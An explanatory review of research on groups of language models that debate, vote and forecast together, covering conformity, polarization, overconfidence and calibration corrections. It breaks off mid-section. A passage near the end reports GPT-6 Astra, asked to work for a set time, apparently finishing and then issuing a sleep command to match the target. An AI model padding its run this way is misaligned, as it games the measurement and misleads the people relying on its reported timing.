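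Voting doesn't correct the error either. When members are right 40% of the time, a vote among five is right 32% of the time, and a vote among 25 only 15%. *Debate or Vote* proves that a large enough vote will nearly always pick the right answer if members individually favour it. By the same reasoning, the vote will nearly always pick a wrong answer if they favour that instead.

### How well does the model fit real debates?

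When five copies of Qwen2.5-7B debated for five rounds, the average member's accuracy stayed at 80% on medical questions and rose by one percentage point on common-sense ones, but it fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic. Random changes on 126 separate questions should mostly cancel out, so a fall that large suggests something was moving members toward wrong answers.

The theorem requires a member's belief to match the average belief of the members it reads. Copies that all read one another meet this condition, and so does a copy that only rereads its own last answer. The lone copy's total count rises by 1 each round, instead of 5 in the debate, so after three rounds its standard deviation would be 0.16 instead of 0.11. In this model, debate therefore hardens a belief faster than isolated revision.

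The condition can fail when each member reads only its neighbours or when members start with different beliefs. In a group with different beliefs, individual members can move closer to the truth or further from it, but the group's combined belief still stays the same on average if everyone reads everyone and starts with the same total count. Diverse members can therefore give the group a better starting point, but they don't make the debate itself more useful, as *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) also points out.

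The biggest simplification is that members count answers and ignore reasons. In the debate about talent and effort described earlier, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer because Qwen3 had found a flaw in its reasoning, which a count of answers leaves out. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by adding extra counts for a member's own criticism of what it has read. The expected belief then moves toward the answer the criticism supports.

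Suppose criticism adds five counts per round in the example above. If four of them go to the right answer, the expected belief in that answer rises from 40% to 53% after one round. If the members share a misconception and only one count goes to the right answer, the belief falls to 33%, then 31%, then 29%. Liu and colleagues use their model to argue for training language models to criticise better, but it also describes how a group could become more confident in a shared error through discussion, which might explain the formal-logic result.

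The steps get smaller because the total count keeps growing. Liu and colleagues add that members' answers become more correlated as they read increasingly similar conversations, so the group's vote is equivalent to fewer independent votes. A debate could therefore improve accuracy for a round or two, then stop improving it or reduce it.

### A theorem in favour of debate

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, conclude instead that debate is more accurate than a majority vote on the first answers. In their model, each question has a true interpretation, which makes the right answer most likely. For each possible interpretation, members consider how well every response fits it and multiply the results. Their theorem also requires a "seed", at least one first-round response that fits the true interpretation better than any other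 interpretation.

Hu and colleagues assume that the responses are independent given the interpretation, but they acknowledge that this assumption can fail when members copy one another or share strong biases. Multiplying odds depends on the same kind of assumption, and model copies that misread a question for the same reason violate it.

Even if the responses are independent, one correct response may not be enough to make the group more accurate. Suppose members start at even odds between the right interpretation and a wrong one, and each response doubles the odds of the interpretation it fits. One right response and four wrong ones leave the right interpretation at odds of 1 to 8, or a probability of 11%. Five wrong responses would leave it at 1 to 32, or 3%. The seed helps, but the group still ends up much further from the truth than it began. The proof requires a group with a seed to become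 more accurate from one round to the next, not just to do better than a group without one.

The last step of the proof has another gap. It shows at most that debate improves the average member, then treats the difference between the average member and a majority vote as negligible in large groups. But that difference is the benefit of voting. If independent members are each right 60% of the time, a majority vote among seven is right 71% of the time, and a vote among 101 is right 98% of the time. Debate could therefore make the average member considerably more accurate, but still less accurate than a majority vote taken without debate.

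The experiments in the same paper are better evidence for debate than the theorem is. Seven copies of a model debated for up to ten rounds on six sets of questions. Debate was more accurate than voting in 15 of 22 comparisons, less accurate in six and tied in one. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better with debate on all six sets, and its largest gain was from 77.8% to 81.8% on a test of judging how well responses follow instructions. On sports questions, though, Llama-3.1-8B scored 81.8% with voting and 74.0% with debate. Many of the differences were small compared with their margins of error.

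The way a program extracts the models' answers can also affect whether debate or voting appears more accurate. Using an extraction method from earlier work, *Debate or Vote* found that debate scored 75% on school mathematics problems and voting scored 67%. When the models had to give their final answers in a fixed format, voting scored 94% and debate 89%.

Debate also pushed the panels in Hu and colleagues' experiments toward being entirely right or entirely wrong. On a set of difficult comparisons between responses, the number of correct members varied widely at first, but by the second round it clustered at zero and seven, the full panel. Some of the panels that ended up entirely wrong had probably started with a correct member, which suggests that in practice one correct member often isn't enough to lead a panel to the right answer.

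Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* that the two theorems describe different situations. Debate is neutral when similar members exchange answers symmetrically, and it corrects errors when someone contributes a correct or very informative response. Copies of one model that all read the same material may have trouble supplying such a response because, as Ji points out, discussion can't reveal a source that none of them has. Debate can also make the group worse when most members have the same mistaken reason for their answer and repeat it.

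### Following the majority

Real panels can reach agreement much faster than the counting model predicts. In the example with five copies, all five would give the same answer about 9% of the time before debate and 12% after one round. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from seven companies judge whether computer programs were correct. On 291 programs, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of debate and to 99.3% after three. The panel's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

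Before the debate, a close vote was a useful warning that the panel might be wrong. Across the full set of 600 programs, the majority was right 65.3% of the time when the judges split four to three and 85.5% of the time otherwise. After three rounds of debate, every wrong verdict on the 291 programs was unanimous, so changing one judge's vote could no longer correct it. When Shu replaced one judge's vote with the result of running some tests on the program, the change corrected the panel's decision in 8 of 2,037 trials before the debate and in none afterward.

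In 96.3% of the cases where judges changed their verdict, they switched to the majority verdict they had been shown. The controls complicate the obvious explanation, which is conformity. In these, Shu asked judges to reconsider a matched set of 280 programs after giving them different information.

| What judges saw before reconsidering | Rise in unanimity, as a share of the rise in full debate |
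|---|---|
| Nothing from other judges | 79.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 69% |
| Other judges' real verdicts, without reasons | 91.5% |
| Other judges' real verdicts and reasons | 100% |

Most of the rise in unanimity happened even when judges saw nothing from one another. In many cases a lone dissenter may have noticed its own mistake, since the majority was already right about nine times in ten on programs like these. Different models might also tend toward the same verdict when they reconsider. Seeing one another's real verdicts raised unanimity further, but seeing the reasons as well added only another 4.3 points.

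However, the judges did follow the others' verdicts when they could see them. They changed about as many verdicts in every condition, so being asked to look again seems to have been enough to prompt changes, but the verdicts they saw influenced the direction of those changes. Even when the verdicts shown were random, 89.5% of the changes followed the majority.

These figures probably don't represent the hardest cases. Shu dropped any program for which a judge's reply was unreadable, and the judges had disagreed about many of those programs. Before debate, 25% of verdicts on the full set were unanimous, compared with 39.5% on the 291 programs that remained.

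### Separating talk from common training

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) tested what happens when copies of one model start with different answers. The study used 100 recorded discussions of the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle. People see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, and decide which to turn over to test a rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The right choice is the vowels and the odd numbers, but people often choose the vowels and the even numbers.

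Shao created one agent for each participant, gave it that person's initial answer and told it to argue from that position. All the agents ran on the same DeepSeek model, in either chat or reasoning mode. Each group of agents therefore began with as much disagreement as the human group, but its members shared the same training.

About a fifth of the people never posted a message, and the records kept their old answers, which made full agreement look rarer than it was. Of the 45 human groups in which everyone posted, 51.1% ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2% of the matching agent groups in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode.

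Agents that started with different answers soon converged. Only 34.6% of chat agents and 17.1% of reasoning agents kept their assigned answer throughout. A different model, Qwen3-14B, also agreed more often than people did. Its groups agreed on a wrong answer 42.0% of the time and on the right one 23.7% of the time.

Shao then reworded the task, replacing the letters and numbers with the words maple, birch, lantern and candle but keeping the logic the same. In reasoning mode, 98.7% of groups still reached full agreement, but the share that agreed on a wrong answer rose from 12.0% to 74.0%. The new words made the rule less natural, so the agents may have misunderstood it. Even so, their agreement was a poor sign of accuracy, since about three in four unanimous groups were wrong.

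To find out how much of the agreement came from discussion, Shao had each agent work on the original task without seeing the other agents' messages.

| Mode | Other agents' messages | Groups in full agreement | Agreed on the right answer | Agreed on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Hidden | 31.0% | 26.3% | 4.7% |
| Chat | Visible | 87.0% | 55.0% | 32.0% |
| Reasoning | Hidden | 91.0% | 91.0% | 0% |
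| Reasoning | Visible | 100% | 88.3% | 11.7% |

In chat mode, most of the agreement depended on agents seeing one another's messages. Shared training can't explain the agreement on its own, because copies of the same model with the same starting answers usually failed to agree when they worked apart. Either conformity or persuasion could explain it, since hiding the messages removed both the other agents' answers and their reasons.

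Discussion among the chat agents raised their rate of agreement by 56 percentage points, with the increase split almost evenly between right and wrong answers. Groups that agreed without contact were right 85% of the time, but groups that agreed after talking were right 63% of the time, so agreement became a worse guide to accuracy.

In reasoning mode, the agents in 91% of groups reached the same answer without communicating. Many had started with different assigned answers, so they most likely dropped those and solved the puzzle the way their shared training had taught them. With discussion, agreement rose only from 91% to 100% of groups, so most of the consensus didn't depend on it. Discussion still did some harm, because every group that agreed without contact was right, but 11.7% of the groups that talked agreed on a wrong answer.

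*TRACE* (2026) suggests treating a debate among copies of one model as roughly equivalent to a single agent, so an extra member helps only to the extent that it adds independence. The paper presents this as a modelling assumption, and it fits the reasoning mode much better than the chat mode. Chat copies working alone disagreed often enough that their rare agreements were informative, and discussion removed much of that information. The reasoning copies were less independent even before discussion.

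We can't tell whether common training also explains the wrong agreements on the reworded task, because Shao hid messages only on the original task, where the reasoning mode usually found the right answer. On the reworded task, the agents might have made the same mistake separately, or they might have talked one another into it.

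## Do groups of models polarize, or plan too optimistically?

Discussion can polarize human groups and make them more optimistic about when they will finish a project. Researchers have looked for polarization in groups of models, but the evidence on planning comes only from models working alone.

### Discussions that ended in compromise

*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the experiment in which French students discussed de Gaulle. Four copies of a model started with assigned ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3. They discussed one question until they agreed, and then each gave a new rating. Because the group started out leaning positive, polarization would have raised its average rating above the initial 1.5.

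Groups did not polarize in trial runs with any of three spreads of opinion. At the widest spread, the one described above, consensus moved 0.58 points toward the centre. The shift was much smaller in the main experiment, averaging 0.09 points toward the centre, with a standard deviation of 0.56, across 24 groups, eight each from DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.7 Flash and Gemma 4 26B. The standard error is about 0.11, so there may be no average shift at all, but one of much more than 0.1 points toward the extreme is unlikely. With one wording of the agents' profiles, the shift was 0.44 points toward the centre, so wording may explain part of the gap between the two results.

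In 21 of the 24 groups, the final average was between 1 and 2, which is what simple compromise would produce. If each member moves halfway toward the average of the other three, the ratings become 1, 1.33, 1.67 and 2, which are much closer together but still average 1.5. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found a similar pattern when groups had to choose cards. Models' revised choices followed their peers' average more closely than people's did, although both models and people still gave some weight to their first answers.

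Liu and colleagues also tried to produce polarization by adding a sentence to every agent's profile. Telling agents that they would rather say what they think than take a middle position raised the number of messages from 2.5 to 6.2 per discussion but barely changed the ratings. Making them more open to unfamiliar arguments raised the average rating by 0.19 points, which could be due to chance. The only clear effect on the ratings came from telling agents that they didn't want to delay the group, which lowered the average by 0.23 points.

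A lack of new arguments may explain why these groups didn't move toward the extremes. Copies of one model know mostly the same arguments, and assigning a copy a rating of 3 doesn't give it new reasons to support that rating. With only 2.5 messages per discussion, at least one of the four members typically said nothing.

The mix of opinions also matters in human groups. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) found that people in one-sided groups moved 0.32 points further from the midpoint of a seven-point scale during discussion. People in groups with both sides moved only 0.04 points, which could be chance. The model groups had nobody on the negative side, so disagreement between opposing sides can't explain their compromise. But they included a neutral member, and their average of 1.5 was milder than the one-sided human groups' starting average of 2.08.

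The choice of models may also have hidden some polarization. Liu and colleagues kept three of seven candidate models, partly because groups of these models left room for opinions to move in either direction. This criterion would have excluded a model whose groups always ended at +3.

### Personas that kept their positions

In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe discussions with much less compromise. They repeated three foreign-policy experiments with groups of GPT-4o agents. Each agent played a person based on real survey answers and was told to stay in character.

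In one task, Policy A would save 200 of 600 lives for certain, while Policy B had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. One group of five began with four members leaning toward A and one toward B. Over seven rounds, messages from the four showed growing impatience to settle on A, but the fifth still chose B in the private survey at the end. Zhu and colleagues conclude from transcripts like this that discussion tended to consolidate initial leanings.

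When nobody changes position, the rule for combining answers decides the outcome. A majority vote or a median would choose Policy A here, while a unanimity rule would produce no decision. In other groups, only the leader's answer counted. In one of these, advisers doubted a trade proposal drafted by China and added tougher enforcement terms, but the leader remained more favourable to it than any of them.

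These discussions don't demonstrate polarization. The group of five started and finished with a four-to-one split, and more insistent language doesn't necessarily mean a more extreme opinion. The transcripts are also selected examples and don't measure how much opinions changed.

Zhu and colleagues measured disagreement after discussion, using the variance of members' final answers. In groups without a leader, agents disagreed more than people did about the two policies. The agents' average variance was 0.203, about that of a five-member group split four to one, compared with 0.130 for people. On the other two tasks, the agents disagreed less than people did. Only 879 of 1,619 eligible pairs of human and model groups had usable answers, so these averages may not represent all the groups.

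Some of the agreement probably came before the discussion. One of those tasks asked whether another country had deliberately caused a deadly incident at sea. In the transcript Zhu and colleagues summarize, all five agents began by urging caution. Agents across the groups kept returning to the phrase "without further information". They had different personas, but the same model read the phrase each time.

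Several differences between the two experiments could explain why agents compromised in one and kept their positions in the other. The agents with ratings had to talk until they agreed, while the agents with personas could keep their own answers in a private survey. Unlike a bare rating, a persona also gives an agent reasons to defend its position, such as being "conservative and conscientious". The agents with ratings could settle on a number in the middle, which wasn't possible in a choice between two policies. The experiments also used different models, and neither varied these features separately.

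When Shao told agents to argue from assigned answers to a logic puzzle, most abandoned those answers. Agents may hold an assigned position longer on a question of values, where there is no solution to discover.

Polarization may also depend on who talks to whom. Zhu and colleagues cite simulations by Piao and colleagues in which agents formed ties with others who shared their views, and their opinions polarized as they kept talking. This pattern across a network doesn't show whether a fixed group would move together toward an extreme.

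### Models expect to succeed

On planning, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* asked models to estimate their chance of success after every step of a software repair. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found large gaps between estimated and actual success on 100 difficult software tasks. Before each attempt, a separate copy of the model read the code and estimated the chance of success.

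| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 22% |

These estimates are optimistic and overconfident, but they didn't always rise during the work. When a copy of Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed attempts in progress, its average estimate fell from 58% at the one-quarter mark to 17% at the three-quarter mark. The Sonnet models' estimates rose, perhaps because those models were judging their own unfinished work. The drop in the reviewer's estimates wasn't very useful, since they fell on successful attempts as well as failed ones.

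Different models can share this optimism without any discussion. The three models predicted the same outcome, success or failure, on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those agreements were correct. Each model was predicting its own attempt, so an agreement probably counted as correct only if all three attempts went as predicted. That is harder than predicting one shared event, but a group of these models would still start most discussions already agreeing on a forecast that is usually wrong.

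When the models instead reviewed finished work with instructions to look for bugs, they agreed on 44% of tasks, and 38% of those agreements were correct. Per 100 tasks, mistaken agreements therefore fell from about 76 to 27, while correct ones rose from about 11 to 17. Some of this improvement may have come from seeing the finished work rather than from the instructions.

### Models expect to take too long

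Models often overestimate how long they will take on a task, which is the opposite of planning too optimistically. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked models how long they would take on 68 short tasks and then timed them. On average, GPT-5's estimates were 7.0 times the actual duration and GPT-4o's were 4.4 times. But the median estimates of two small open models were too low.

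In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) tested newer models on 222 tasks, many of them much longer. Depending on the model, 63% to 83% of the forecasts were too high.

| Study | Model | Typical forecast as a multiple of actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Garikaparthi | GPT-5 | 6.1 |
| Garikaparthi | GPT-4o | 3.6 |
| Garikaparthi | Qwen3-8B | 0.78 |
| Garikaparthi | OLMo3-7B | 0.55 |
| Ofengenden and Andriushchenko | GPT-5.6 Sol | About 3 |
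| Ofengenden and Andriushchenko | GPT-6 Astra | 1.4 |
| Ofengenden and Andriushchenko | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.3 |

The first study reports medians and the second geometric means, so small differences between the two sets don't mean much.

Garikaparthi suggests that models learn from their training text how long tasks take people but have no access to their own speed. A model may therefore predict minutes for work it finishes in seconds. This can't be the whole explanation for newer models, which distinguish their own speed from a person's. In a preliminary test, Claude Fable 5 estimated that a skilled professional would take about four times as long as the model itself.

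Overestimating the time isn't optimism, because finishing early is the favourable outcome. It isn't overconfidence either, because an estimate of "fifteen minutes" doesn't indicate how sure the model is. Measuring overconfidence would require a range or a probability of meeting a deadline.

These results look like the reverse of the planning fallacy, but both studies measured the time until the model stopped working, even if its answer was wrong. The human studies usually measured the time until people actually finished the work. Models could therefore overestimate how long they will run and still underestimate how long it will take to get the job done. For example, an agent that predicts 15 minutes and submits a broken program after six has overestimated its running time, but anyone waiting for a working program may have to wait much longer than 15 minutes.

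A group's "shared optimism" therefore depends on what it is predicting. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol may all expect a five-minute task to take them 15 minutes. If discussion exaggerates their error, the forecast might rise to 20 minutes. If discussion instead focuses them on what will go right, as it seems to in human planning groups, the forecast might fall to ten minutes, which is more optimistic but also more accurate.

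### The missing group experiment

No published experiment appears to have asked a group of models to discuss a plan and predict when they would finish, then timed them carrying it out. Kaddour and colleagues call it an open question how uncertainty behaves in systems with several agents. Overconfidence might compound as work passes from one agent to another, or different perspectives might correct it.

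Several conclusions from human planning groups are therefore untested for models:

- Discussion makes groups predict earlier finishing times for their own work.
- This happens because members concentrate on what will help them succeed.
- Members with different jobs can raise a low estimate by pointing out forgotten tasks. Models with different job titles may not have different knowledge to share.

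People are too optimistic only about their own work, but in experiments on single models, ownership doesn't seem to affect predictions of success in the same way. In a small test by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own solutions higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's solutions higher than its own. Both models were overconfident about both sets of solutions.

People also tend to neglect their past record when they plan. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* offered models nine coding jobs in a row, and they gained a dollar for each success and lost a dollar for each failure. The researchers chose the jobs so that each model could do about half of them. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its results and was accepting about half the jobs by the fifth offer, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour. A group might remind its members of past failures,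 or it might discuss only the current job.

A group experiment would also need to prevent forecasts from affecting the finishing time. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked GPT-6 Astra to work for a set period, it stopped within 5% of that time in 63% of runs. In 14 of 158 runs they reviewed, it appeared to finish and then used a sleep command to wait. A group that knew its forecast could match it in the same way. Researchers could avoid this by giving the work to agents that haven't seen the forecast, and by stopping the clock only when the result passes its tests.

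## Does deliberation improve models' forecasts of real events?

Researchers have also scored groups of models on their forecasts of public events. These questions suit a study of overconfidence because every answer is a probability, and models can't have learned the outcome if the event happened after their training ended. In most experiments, discussion changed the Brier score by about 0.01 or less, which is hard to measure with a few hundred questions.

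### One exchange among three models

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, used 202 yes-or-no questions from a tournament for AI forecasters on the site Metaculus, such as whether new US claims for unemployment benefits would exceed 220,000 in a particular week. Three models forecast each question separately, read one another's probabilities and reasons, and then forecast again. The group's forecast was the median of the three both before and after this exchange, so the study compares deliberation with pooling the same models' independent forecasts.

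Diverse groups consisted of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Homogeneous groups consisted of three copies of one of these models. Either all members received the same background information, or each received a different part of it.

| Group | Background information | Log loss before | Log loss after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Diverse | Divided | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
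| Homogeneous | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Homogeneous | Divided | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Only the diverse groups with shared information improved significantly, and that result is borderline because a standard correction for running four tests requires a p-value below 0.0125. The improvement in their Brier score, from 0.162 to 0.153, is also borderline (p = 0.014).

The difference between diverse and homogeneous groups may be slightly better supported than either change alone. With shared information, the two changes differ by 0.040, or about 2.5 standard errors if we treat them as independent. But nearly 90% of the homogeneous groups' worsening came from the Gemini groups, whose log loss rose from 0.651 to 0.703. The GPT-5 groups got worse by only 0.009, and the Claude groups improved by 0.002. The apparent harm from deliberating with copies of the same model could therefore be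 mostly specific to one 2025 model.

The diverse groups probably didn't improve just from reconsidering the question, because the homogeneous groups also reconsidered it and didn't improve. But the diverse groups could have improved without learning any new arguments. The less accurate models may have just moved their forecasts toward those of the more accurate ones, as some of Dalkey's students did with their answers.

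Schneider and Schramm found no consistent change in calibration. They judged this by eye from calibration curves, so they could have missed a small rise in overconfidence. The scores became more spread out in all four conditions. This may be because the forecasts became more extreme, since more extreme forecasts score better when right and much worse when wrong, but other changes could also have spread the scores.

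The experiment provides little evidence about whether models can pool different facts. Schneider and Schramm expected discussion to help most when each member had its own information. But that information, short model-written summaries of comments by Metaculus users, didn't significantly improve even the separate forecasts, so members may have had little worth sharing.

With 202 questions, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a true Brier-score change of about 0.010 in the diverse groups with shared information. Bosse (2026) describes a 1,417-question benchmark that can detect differences of 0.004. A set that large would be much better for testing effects of this size.

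### Giving each member different evidence

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, tried to make sure that members had something to tell each other. Their system, InfoDelphi, uses three copies of one model and works like this:

1. A program ranks up to 20 documents by how closely their words match the question, and gives the top half to every member.
2. It deals out the rest like cards, so each member gets three or four documents that the others don't have.
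3. Each member makes a forecast and writes its reasons, citing the documents it relied on.
4. Members read one another's reasons and the full text of every cited document, but not one another's probabilities. They then forecast again.
5. The program averages the second forecasts and moves the average toward 30%.

Human Delphi panels usually see the group's numbers and few of its reasons, and InfoDelphi does the opposite. The last step uses this formula:

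final forecast = 30% + w × (average − 30%)

The weight w is 0.5 when the average is above 30% and 0.8 when it is below. An average of 90% therefore becomes 60%, and one of 10% becomes 14%. Li and colleagues corrected high averages more strongly because the model was most overconfident when it expected an event to happen.

One question was whether the singer Sabrina Carpenter would say "nervous" on *Saturday Night Live*. Two members gave this 68% and 72%, partly because she had used the word in a recent interview. The third gave it 22%, arguing that any particular word is unlikely to come up in a short appearance. After reading that argument, the other two dropped to 28% and 24%. She didn't say it. When all three members read all the documents and debated in the usual way, they settled on 68%.

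### Debate that lost to a constant

Li and colleagues tested the system on 250 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and 231 from FutureX, a forecasting benchmark. Every method used GPT-5.4-mini and the same documents. The table gives Brier scores before and after the correction toward 30%, which Li and colleagues also applied to the rival methods.

| Method | Polymarket | Polymarket, corrected | FutureX | FutureX, corrected |
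|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single-agent method | 0.1937 | 0.1665 | 0.2596 | 0.2146 |
| Median of five separate forecasts | 0.1992 | 0.1701 | 0.2888 | 0.2309 |
| Standard debate | 0.1815 | 0.1650 | 0.2433 | 0.2064 |
| InfoDelphi | 0.1647 | 0.1575 | 0.2212 | 0.2006 |

Before correction, standard debate beat both the best single agent and the median of separate forecasts. But on both question sets, it did worse than a constant forecast that gave every question the same probability, equal to the share of events in that set that happened. This constant forecast would have scored 0.1782 on the Polymarket set, where 23.2% of the events happened, and 0.2290 on FutureX.

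This comparison is slightly unfair because nobody knows the exact base rate in advance. But guessing 30% for every Polymarket question would still have scored about 0.183, almost the same as debate.

The debaters could tell likelier events from less likely ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.711 on Polymarket, but their probabilities were so badly calibrated that this ability's benefit was cancelled out. The correction toward 30% recovers much of that benefit, which is why debate's score improves to 0.1650 without any new information.

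The correction also shrinks debate's lead over a single agent on the Polymarket questions from 0.012 to 0.0015. The best single agent there had a slightly higher AUROC (0.722), so debate's advantage came from better calibration, not better discrimination. On FutureX, debate kept a lead of about 0.008 after correction and also had the higher AUROC.

The methods in these comparisons also used different prompts. The debaters used InfoDelphi's prompt, which instructs forecasters to start from a base rate and distrust indirect evidence. Some of debate's lead over separate forecasts may therefore come from better instructions.

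### Did splitting the evidence cause the improvement?

Li and colleagues attribute the gains to members having different evidence rather than to discussion alone. When all members had the same documents, their disagreement fell by about three quarters after one round, and their errors became almost perfectly correlated. The drop in disagreement is direct evidence that the members converged, whereas forecast errors always look somewhat correlated because they share an outcome. Members with split evidence stayed much further apart.

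Group members agreed more when they all had the same evidence than when it was split among them, but their individual forecast probabilities ended up equally extreme either way.

Three results complicate the claim that split evidence was responsible for the better scores.

The first comes from groups that read all the documents but didn't see one another's probabilities. On the Polymarket questions, hiding the probabilities alone improved debate's score from 0.1815 to 0.1649, practically the same as InfoDelphi's uncorrected 0.1647, so splitting the evidence was unnecessary there. On FutureX, hiding the probabilities barely helped, leaving debate at 0.2426, and splitting the evidence was significantly better at 0.2212. The FutureX result therefore supports the explanation, while the Polymarket result suggests that members were following each other's numbers.

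Discussion itself also contributed little. Members with split evidence scored 0.1698 on Polymarket when they never communicated and 0.1647 after discussion, but the difference wasn't significant. About 70% of InfoDelphi's uncorrected lead over standard debate existed before any discussion. Li and colleagues didn't test members who had all the evidence and used the same prompt but never communicated, so we can't tell whether standard debate improved or worsened those members' forecasts.

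InfoDelphi's lead over standard debate is no longer statistically significant on either dataset once both methods receive the same correction. On Polymarket, the remaining lead is 0.0076, with a 95% confidence interval from a lead of 0.0154 to a deficit of 0.0003. The interval is wider on FutureX. Li and colleagues chose the correction using the Polymarket questions, so only FutureX tests it on new questions.

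The theory behind the system doesn't settle the question either. Li and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, splitting evidence among members makes their errors less correlated. In one version, each document adds an independent error, and a member's error is the average over the documents it reads. Suppose there are 24 documents, and each of three members reads 12 that they all share and four that no one else reads. The variance of the group's average error is then 17% lower than if all three had read the same 16 documents.

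But someone designing a group could let everyone read all 24 documents. Under the same assumptions, the split group's variance is 25% higher than that of a group that reads everything, because the split group's average gives too little weight to the private documents. The model explains why splitting the evidence makes errors less alike, but not why it would work better than giving everyone all the evidence.

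A more likely explanation is that language models don't weigh documents evenly. A vivid item, such as the interview in which Carpenter said "nervous", can outweigh everything else a member reads, but this is less likely to happen to all three members if each reads it alongside different material. The FutureX results fit this account, though the experiment doesn't test it directly.

#### When everyone has the same gap

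Splitting evidence among members can't help when all the documents leave out the same fact. InfoDelphi's members forecast whether the American football player Jaelan Phillips would change teams before a deadline, and none of them had a report of a possible trade. Their initial probabilities were 18%, 18% and 27%. After deliberating, they moved to 12%, 14% and 14%, but the trade happened.

The members seem to have treated one another's failure to find evidence as further evidence, even though all their documents came from the same search. Their average fell from 21% to 13%, though none of them had learned anything about a trade. Li and colleagues chose this single case to illustrate a failure, but it does show a forecasting group becoming more confident in a shared error.

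Another group was 94–96% sure that Starbucks would say "comparable sales" on an earnings call. The company's usual phrase is "comparable store sales", which didn't count. All three members missed the distinction, and discussion left their forecasts almost unchanged. The correction lowered the final figure to 62%, which reduced the error.

### Averaging separate forecasts

Researchers successfully pooled models' independent forecasts before they tried deliberation. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov summarize a 2024 study by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, which combined forecasts from twelve language models and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between them and the forecasts of a crowd of 925 people. This doesn't prove the two were equally accurate, but it set a standard for more complicated systems to beat.

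The median of five separate forecasts in Li and colleagues' comparison is a weak version of this method, because the forecasts came from five copies of one model and lacked the variety of twelve different models.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested averaging against more elaborate ways of combining forecasts. In its system, from the investment firm Bridgewater, ten copies of a model search the news separately. Each copy bases its next search on its earlier results, so the copies end up with different evidence without anyone dividing it among them. A supervisor, another copy of the model, then reads all ten sets of reasons.

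They tried several versions on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that also includes forecasts from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

| Final forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One of the ten, picked at random | 0.1182 |
| Mean of the ten | 0.1140 |
| Median of the ten | 0.1138 |
| Supervisor picks the one it thinks best | 0.1191 |
| Supervisor reads all ten and writes its own | 0.1168 |
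| Supervisor also searches for facts to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |

Alur and colleagues found that a supervisor that only read the forecasts did worse than a simple average and gave too much weight to unusual opinions. The version that did better looks for points where the members disagree, such as the base rate for an event, and runs new searches to resolve them. The system uses the supervisor's forecast only when the supervisor has high confidence in its change, and otherwise keeps the average.

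This fits the pattern in human groups, where discussion helped most when it brought in missing information. But the best supervisor beat the mean by only 0.0015, which could easily be chance with 498 questions. Averaging had already improved on a single forecast by 0.0042, nearly three times as much.

Li and colleagues also ran a version of this system on their Polymarket questions, where it scored 0.1897, worse than standard debate. That version had only the fixed set of documents, so its supervisor lacked the ability to search for new information, which seemed to help in the original.

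#### Opposite corrections for confidence

Alur and colleagues push the combined forecasts away from 50% by multiplying the logarithm of the odds by √3, or about 1.73, whereas InfoDelphi usually makes them more moderate. Their system changes a forecast of 70% to 81% and a forecast of 20% to 8%. InfoDelphi changes the same forecasts to 50% and 22%.

Both corrections improved the scores of the systems they were designed for. Alur and colleagues found that their model, OpenAI's o3, was too cautious, giving probabilities such as 60% to events that should have been given 85%. GPT-5.4-mini was overconfident on questions where most events didn't happen. This contrast means that overconfidence isn't a fixed property of AI forecasts, but the systems also gathered evidence differently, so we can't tell how much of the contrast comes from the models.

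Correcting the forecasts by pushing them away from 50% mattered more than the supervisor. The correction improved Alur and colleagues' score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.1110, though that difference wasn't significant. They report 0.1076 both for the complete system and for what they describe as a corrected simple average, so it's unclear whether the supervisor adds anything after the correction.

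On a harder set of 1,610 questions from a prediction market, the complete system scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111 (lower is better). A weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the system's forecasts, scored 0.106. The system's forecasts were less accurate than the market price, but they contained information the price didn't reflect.

### Dividing the work instead of debating

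In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's comparison, described earlier, debate scored slightly worse than averaging because its discrimination was weaker. They had expected debate to improve calibration in return, but it didn't.

They also tested two groups whose members had different jobs:

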